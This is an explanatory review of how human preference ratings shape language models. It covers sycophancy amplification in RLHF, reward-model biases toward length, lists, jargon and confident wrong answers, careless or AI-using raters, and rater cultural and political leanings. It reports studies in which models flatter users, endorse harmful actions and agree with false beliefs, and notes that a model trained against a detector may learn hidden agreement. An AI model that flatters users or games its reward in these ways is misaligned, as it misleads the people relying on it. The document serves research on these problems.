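| Agreement before training | After training at β = 2 | After training at β = 10 |
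|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 2% | 5% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |

A model with high confidence in the correct answer changes less because training can only reweight answers that the model already gives. If it hardly ever says that muscle turns into fat, whatever the user suggests, training has little agreement to amplify. The change in percentage points is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a model that starts at 30% and about 0.02 for one that starts at 2%. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but the last column of the table suggests a limit to that protection. At β = 10, which matches the penalty strength of 0.1 in the first section's examples, a model that initially agrees 2% of the time ends up agreeing in three answers out of four.

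### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues traced the reward advantage of agreeing answers to comparisons in which raters chose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They proved that, with unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward advantage of agreeing answers equals the average log-odds of raters choosing them over corrections. The advantage of 0.5 in the example above corresponds to 62% of raters choosing the agreeing answer, and it was enough to raise agreement from 30% to 54%.

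Real raters do not follow the formula exactly, but the researchers showed that the reward still favours agreement if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

The average advantage of agreeing answers determines whether agreement rises or falls only when training is weak. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Those rare, large losses make the average reward of agreeing answers slightly lower than that of corrections. But at β = 2, training almost eliminates the gushing answers and makes the other agreeing answers more common, so agreement still rises from 30% to 46%. This is why the theorem uses the exponentiated reward.

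Collecting prompts from both sides of an argument does not remove this bias. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model can learn to score such answers higher, whether the user is a climate sceptic or an opponent of the sceptics.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater and the user are then the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that ratings from users produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people.

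In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used an AI grader on three sets of preference data to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Preference data | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
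|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to choose as if they were the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors who use the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the gap was about 14 points when users made valid factual claims, which a good answer should agree with. These results weaken the idea that paid raters generally teach models to flatter.

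The results for users are less reassuring. When someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred the more agreeable answer, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers preferred it only slightly. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This fits the conjecture but does not establish it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

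Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even sound ratings could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, because raters will rightly reward agreement when most of the claims in a dataset are valid. They did not train any models on the human data to test this.

### Tests of the theory and a penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score answers higher for agreeing with the user. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which a user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, an AI model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the user's mistake. Public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128.

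Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for reward models of different designs and sizes, up to about 7 billion parameters. The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before that training.

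The last two results support the theory's prediction about direction, but the 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone and length of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for this. Their reward models were also smaller than those many companies use. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't really a misconception. On most prompts, the correction received the higher reward, so optimising for that reward would have made the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

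They also propose a remedy, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The right size for the penalty is

λ = (1/β) · log(M₁/M₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the model still agrees 30% of the time after training. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. It therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the ratings. It does nothing about the 30% that was there at the start. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would cost too much, so in practice a developer would use one value for all of them.

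The penalty requires a detector to tell whether an answer endorses the user's belief. This is hard to detect when users only hint at what they think, or when an answer supports them by leaving things out. A detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not try their penalty in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward before picking the best answer.

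The penalty also works only if the developer knows which beliefs are false. Otherwise, it would penalize a model for agreeing with users who are right. A developer can look up the answer to the muscle question, but there may be no answer to look up for a claim like the attempted proof in the previous section.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI feedback. But an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that AI feedback can also be biased towards agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model using an AI judge that favoured either one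 of 20 such values or its opposite. Models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

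### Advice that people prefer

Most of these tests used factual questions. People also ask AI models whether their own actions were right, and the only standard for the answer may be what other people think. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is an average over general requests for advice and posts from Reddit (Stanford, 2026).

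The Reddit posts came from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

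A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them, counting only answers that explicitly took a side. A typical model gave about 1,400 such answers.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and the effects were larger. Making the answer sound more like a machine, or telling participants that it came from an AI, made no significant difference.

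Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model that gave them more, and were more inclined to use it again. A company collects these signals when it counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and repeat visits. The study did not train a model on them, but its participants, like ChatGPT's users in April 2025, judged advice about their own behaviour before they could see the results of following it.

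### Newer models

The models in Cheng and colleagues' study are now old, and developers have worked on the problem since. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. But *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests how models respond to people seeking personal advice.

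Progress is hard to judge because researchers measure different things. ELEPHANT ranked Gemini the least sycophantic model tested. SycEval, which checks whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, ranked it the most sycophantic. A model can keep its correct answers when challenged and still tell people that they behaved well, or the reverse. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count, especially gentler ones such as softening criticism to spare someone's feelings.

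In the broadest recent comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so a model can largely avoid this kind of sycophancy, at least when tested on single messages. Companies have since replaced even the newest models tested, which included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

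Across the 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% for users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% for users who seemed open to correction. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made every model more agreeable, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had similarly suspected in 2025 that memory of the user made sycophancy worse in some cases.

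## Raters' personal habits and lapses

Besides liking answers that agree with them, many raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, or the one with bullet points, and some stop paying attention. As the first section showed, training can turn a slight preference that many raters share into a nearly fixed rule.

### From a leaning to a rule

Suppose that when only one of two answers contains a list, raters choose it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the list adds 0.64 to the reward. Because a reward model gives each answer a fixed score, it always scores the answer with the list higher if the two are otherwise equal. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of producing the list answer rather than the plain one by about 600.

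Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reported the 65.5% figure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, from a sample of 2,500 comparisons in Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They then tested four reward models trained on this collection by changing one feature of the answers at a time. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions so that any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting would be present in both. In one example, the plain version says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version says it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

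They did this with 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as correct. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves, because the questions often needed specialist knowledge.

The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred it about as often, so this preference was seldom an error by the study's standard. But the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority slightly more than half the time.

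The training data partly explain this. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a much weaker preference than the one for lists. They may not have liked jargon at all. In ordinary data, technical words often accompany real expertise, and a reward model can learn to reward the words instead of the expertise. Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten answers, but −0.12 with people's.

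### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the reward models by training them on 500 to 1,000 new examples for each feature. To make each example, they took a comparison in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models to still prefer the winning answer.

| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose it (points) | Change in error rate (points, with 95% interval) |
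|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The average error rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. After retraining, the reward models chose long answers less often but were not much better at predicting which ones people liked. Their choices on structure had already matched people's, so training them against lists could only make them worse. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the human judgements used as the standard, because the three judges often split two to one.

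### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about the preference for longer answers for years, and some have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a standard test. They used school maths problems, which have known answers. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length and a padded correct one nearly three times as long.

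The oldest of the five did no better than chance at picking the correct answer over the wrong one when the correct answer was short, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite fault, and padding the correct answer made them more likely to prefer the wrong one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers.

All five reward models also favoured confident answers, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Their scores also depended on the order of the options, on whether an answer agreed with the user and, weakly, on whether it resembled the style of a particular language model.

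Fein and colleagues corrected some of these faults without retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over padded correct answers and over short ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents padding. They then removed that direction from every answer:

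h − (p·h)p

In the oldest model, this cut the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Correcting for length, hedging and order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method can also remove useful information. When the researchers used it to make the confidence ratings that reward models prefer match correctness, the correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.27 to 0.10 in another.

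It failed on agreement with users because weakening the preference for agreeing with their mistakes also weakened the preference for agreeing with them when they were right. The study did not examine the people behind the training data, so it cannot show how many of these faults came from raters.

### Raters who lose track

Wu, whose flipped-label experiments are described in the first section, also tested whether people keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

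In one experiment, 50 people chose between answers, and the page then swapped four of each person's choices for the answers they had rejected. The participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of them missed all four. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer instead, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

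The original choices may have been sound despite the 91% figure, and nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation matched the answer the person had first picked, so some people remembered their choice without noticing the swap. Still, the result suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to check them.

Wu's experiments flipped labels at random rather than using these people's choices. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unaltered comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Careless ratings may therefore make a reward model more dependent on surface features, as well as adding noise to the reward. With half the labels flipped, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers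 was no better than choosing at random, yet the highest score kept rising as more answers were added.

### Raters who let AI do the work

Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026) that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Another said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, a company that hires some of these contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

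They are hard to catch. An internal document tells the people who review contractors' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

Like the misclicks in the first section, random choices, and even deliberately bad ones by a small minority of raters, would usually shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it. Raters who all consult the same chatbot could do more harm, because its biases would appear in the data as the independent judgements of many people. Their agreement would also make them look reliable. Cox's report is based on a few workers' accounts and one company's statement, so it cannot show how common these behaviours are.

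### Strain during the work

A rater's judgement might also change over a shift or months of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define a "rater state shift" as a systematic and lasting change in a rater's condition during the work. They define a "rater state confound" as a preference that reflects this condition instead of a stable judgement of the answer. They predict that people under sustained strain will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort before any practical help.

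If so, the trained models should be unusually comforting on prompts about crisis, grief or loneliness, but no warmer than usual on neutral questions. General training for a warm tone would instead make them warmer on all prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for changes in topics, models and instructions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit procedure and a pilot study but report no data of their own. The evidence they cite for strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material rather than compare answers. The most direct test would check whether raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing material, but only companies hold the records needed for it. Tests on finished models could not establish why a model offers extra comfort in a crisis, because its developer might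 have trained it to do so on purpose.

### Modelling each rater's errors

If some raters are careless or poorly informed, developers could estimate how reliable each one is and adjust for it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) both describe a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number for the rater:

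P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(r(A) − r(B))))

At a = 1 this is the ordinary formula. At a = 0 the rater chooses at random, and when a is very large the rater always picks the better answer. If a is negative, the rater tends to pick the worse answer, and the developer can learn from those votes by reversing them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) says that Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, can detect and correct such reversed votes.

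Without an answer key, researchers have to estimate raters' reliability by comparing raters with one another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preferences, scores each rater against them, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats. This can identify someone who clicks at random. But if most raters share a taste for long answers, such a method will tend to treat that taste as part of the true preferences and give lower scores to raters who lack it.

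Raters may also be conscientious but know little about the subject. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how closely a rater's choices can be expected to reflect what the rater actually values. In a test where ratings were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those produced by existing methods.

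The formula above shows how this could happen. Suppose raters choose the accurate answer only 55% of the time, because they can rarely tell which one is accurate. Under the ordinary formula, accuracy adds only 0.2 to the reward. If the developer knows that a is 0.25 for such questions, the same votes imply that accuracy adds 0.8. But dividing by a would also enlarge any preference for longer answers on those questions, unless the model specifies which features the raters couldn't judge.

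Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model leanings of this kind directly. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer names a feature, such as length, and each rater k gets a number θₖ for how much that rater favours it:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ(A) − δ(B)))))

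Here δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. If both answers have it, the bias cancels. Suppose a short answer, A, is 1 point better than a long answer, B, and the rater has a bias of 1 point towards long answers. The rater will choose each answer half the time. Ordinary DPO would treat the answers as equally good, but BA-DPO can still identify A as better.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested BA-DPO on 60 simulated raters with known biases towards answers signed with certain kinds of first name. The starting models used each kind about equally often. Ordinary DPO raised the favoured kinds to between 96% and 99% of answers, while BA-DPO kept them between 49% and 61%.

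They then used MultiPref, a dataset with judgements from 227 real raters. DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in a small model and 68 tokens longer in a larger one, and BA-DPO removed about half the increase. An older method that penalises length directly removed 77 to 89% of it, but left the models favouring short answers, much like the overcorrected reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests. An AI model judged the answers' quality and its scores rose with length, so it is unclear whether BA-DPO's shorter answers were worse. BA-DPO corrects only for features the developer names.

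### Bias or good taste

Even with unlimited ratings, BA-DPO cannot work out how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose two raters compare answers that differ only in length. Rater 1 picks the longer one 73% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 1 in the formula, and Rater 2 picks it half the time, an advantage of 0. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Real value of length | Rater 1's bias | Rater 2's bias |
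|---|---|---|---|
| Length is worthless and Rater 1 is biased towards it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Length is valuable and Rater 2 is biased against it | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Length has some value and both raters are biased | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In every row, the value and the bias add up to 1 for Rater 1 and 0 for Rater 2, so all three explanations predict the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues proved that, in general, if shared comparisons link the raters, the ratings determine the differences between their biases but not the average bias. The average matters most for training because the policy has no information about which rater will judge its output.

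The developer has to settle the average some other way. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, which preserves any bias that model had. A developer can instead set a target, such as using each kind of name half the time. The decision has large effects. At a penalty strength of 0.1, counting 0.5 of reward as quality instead of bias multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 150.

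Better experiments can help distinguish bias from a preference for useful features. MultiPref's raters picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did so only about a third of the time. This is probably because longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information, while the study's longer answers had been rewritten and contained mostly padding. That is a good reason to treat a preference for padding as bias. The study is less helpful for lists, which people and reward models both liked. Because it took the majority's choice as correct, it cannot show whether lists help readers or merely look helpful.

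Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average bias from a few judgements by people known to be unbiased. Identifying those people requires an independent standard, such as the answers to Fein and colleagues' maths problems. Essays and personal advice often have no such standard.

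## Raters' culture and politics

On a question such as whether abortion is wrong, a developer has no answer key and no unbiased people to consult. Raters will answer according to their upbringing, religion and politics, so by choosing raters, the developer partly decides which views the model will express.

### Who the raters are

Two early OpenAI papers give some idea of who the raters were. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 21 raters answered a voluntary survey, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar survey for InstructGPT, which 19 raters answered. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or about four people each, and Americans 17%. About three quarters of the 19 were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a degree.

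OpenAI also selected the InstructGPT raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates ranked a set of answers and flagged sensitive ones, and the researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Even raters from different backgrounds therefore had to give ratings similar to the researchers' own.

Raters' backgrounds make little difference on some subjects. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, chose the better course of action in a range of scenarios, and their preferences hardly differed between demographic groups.

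Researchers need ratings linked to the people who gave them to find out where background does matter. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

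The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also differed on which model was best.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. The model chosen by 100 American men tended to suit Americans in general less well than the one chosen by a representative 100. When 100 white Americans chose, the population's average rating was, if anything, slightly higher, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw its answers alongside those of other models.

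PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, partly because the researchers recruited large census-matched samples in the UK and the US.

### Whose opinions the models expressed

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made an early comparison between models' opinions and the public's. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, recorded the probability of each option, and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the match is

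1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one set into the other. Suppose the four options run from "a great deal" to "not at all", a group splits evenly between the first two, and a model always picks the first. Half the group would have to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the match is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

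The table compares two OpenAI models of the time. Davinci was trained only on internet text, while text-davinci-003 was also trained on human feedback.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
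| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did, but the drop was smaller for liberals and the wealthy. Santurkar and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. One reason for the poorer match is that text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option a probability above 99%, while people within real groups disagree. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which the researchers call close to a caricature of liberal opinion. On religion, however, its answers were closer to those of conservatives, and a feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, matched much the same groups as models without such training.

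A finished model's answers reflect several stages of training, so they do not show which answers its reward model scored higher. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven public reward models directly. Elle had them score each possible answer to each survey question, then converted the scores into shares with the same kind of formula that predicts raters' choices. Elle compared these shares with people's answers, using 493 of the Pew questions and, separately, the PRISM data.

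The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people earning under $30,000 relatively well, but were a poor match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The models' rankings of the groups, from best matched to worst, were mostly similar. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, and for income groups it was 0.91.

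This is almost the reverse of the pattern in text-davinci-003, and closer to what Santurkar and colleagues found in models without feedback training. The method may explain part of the difference, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally produces nearly even shares, which will look most like the answers of a divided group, whatever that group believes.

Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the text does not reveal who planted the bomb. On such questions, two of the reward models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to give the stereotyped answer the highest reward. Beaver never preferred the answer that the culprit was unknown. Overall, the models did worse on questions about disabled people than about some other groups.

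In a second test, the reward models scored different ways to continue a text. For example, a sentence introducing an Arab man could be followed by a statement that he was a pacifist, a statement that he was probably a terrorist, or an unrelated remark about a dog. UltraRM tended to prefer the stereotype for every kind of group, and LLM-Blender did so for racial groups. Three others showed no clear preference, even for relevant continuations over unrelated ones, so they may have been too weak to recognise a stereotype.

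Finally, Elle added a description of who should be answering to the prompt, such as someone born female, and tested three wordings. The descriptions had a small effect on how well the reward models matched that group's real answers (0.064 to 0.148, where 0.1 is conventionally small), and most of the models matched the groups better without them. Adding a description made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely. Elle collected most of these results in 2024, and developers have since released newer reward models.

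### Raters or the starting model

It is unclear whether the raters caused these leanings. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups text-davinci-003 matched best resembled the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and educated. But they warned that this resemblance does not establish the cause, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. The published InstructGPT survey results also do not cover politics or income, and most of the respondents were not American. Some of the reward models in Elle's study are even harder to trace to particular people. Starling's developers, for example, used AI feedback.

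There is also good evidence that some leanings come from the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The researchers had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

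Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Gemma and Llama before any preference training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. In both families, though, words about relationships outnumbered those about personal achievement among the ten highest-scoring words, by 5 to 0 on average for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

The policy may also acquire most of its values before it learns from ratings. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that, in experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen 3, training on sample answers generally set a model's values and later preference training rarely changed them. Contractors wrote many of the sample answers for InstructGPT, so they may have influenced its values more through those answers than through their ratings.

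When training shifts a model's political answers, the shift need not match anyone's politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers differed substantially from the original model's, but they usually changed in similar ways, with no clear lean to the left or right.

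The best evidence that the choice of raters affects a model comes from an experiment that varied the raters and kept the starting models the same. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to a shared pool of prompts about gender. They estimated that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. They then trained copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

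These differences are modest, and the study did not test the trained models' political opinions. It shows that raters' backgrounds can affect a model, but not that they caused the leanings Santurkar and colleagues measured.

### How 60% becomes 88%

Even when raters influence a model, it may not reproduce the balance of their opinions. Suppose they choose between an answer that supports a new law and one that opposes it, and 60% choose the supportive answer. The difference in reward between the two answers is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward, so training multiplies the odds of the supportive answer by 1.5^β. At β = 5 that is about 7.6, so a model that began by giving both answers equally often would now give the supportive answer 88% of the time.

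This model would match the raters' 60–40 split only at β = 1. Ouyang and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.02, which corresponds to β = 50. At that setting, the ideal policy would almost never give the minority's answer. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal policy, but this is one way a model could come to give a single option 99% of the time even though its raters were divided.

As with sycophancy, the result also depends on how often the starting model gave each answer. If it gave the majority's answer 10% of the time, the same training would raise that only to 46%.

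### What pooled ratings hide

When raters choose between an answer that supports a law and one that opposes it, a 60–40 split in favor of the supportive answer can arise in at least two ways. Every rater might be torn and choose the supportive answer 60% of the time, or 60% of the raters might always choose it while the other 40% never do. The pooled data look the same in both cases and produce the same reward model. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to record who made each choice and collect several choices from each person.

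*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. In its main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

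Comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, so they don't show how much more the information matters to low-income students than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

When raters compare more than two answers, the majority's favourite may not get the highest reward. The researchers proved that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

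For example, suppose answer A supports the law, B proposes a compromise and C declines to comment. Sixty per cent of raters like A best, then B, then C. The other 40% like B best, then C, then A.

| Answer | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (supports the law) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (compromise) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (no comment) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

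B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. A's supporters also have a reason to lie. If they pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

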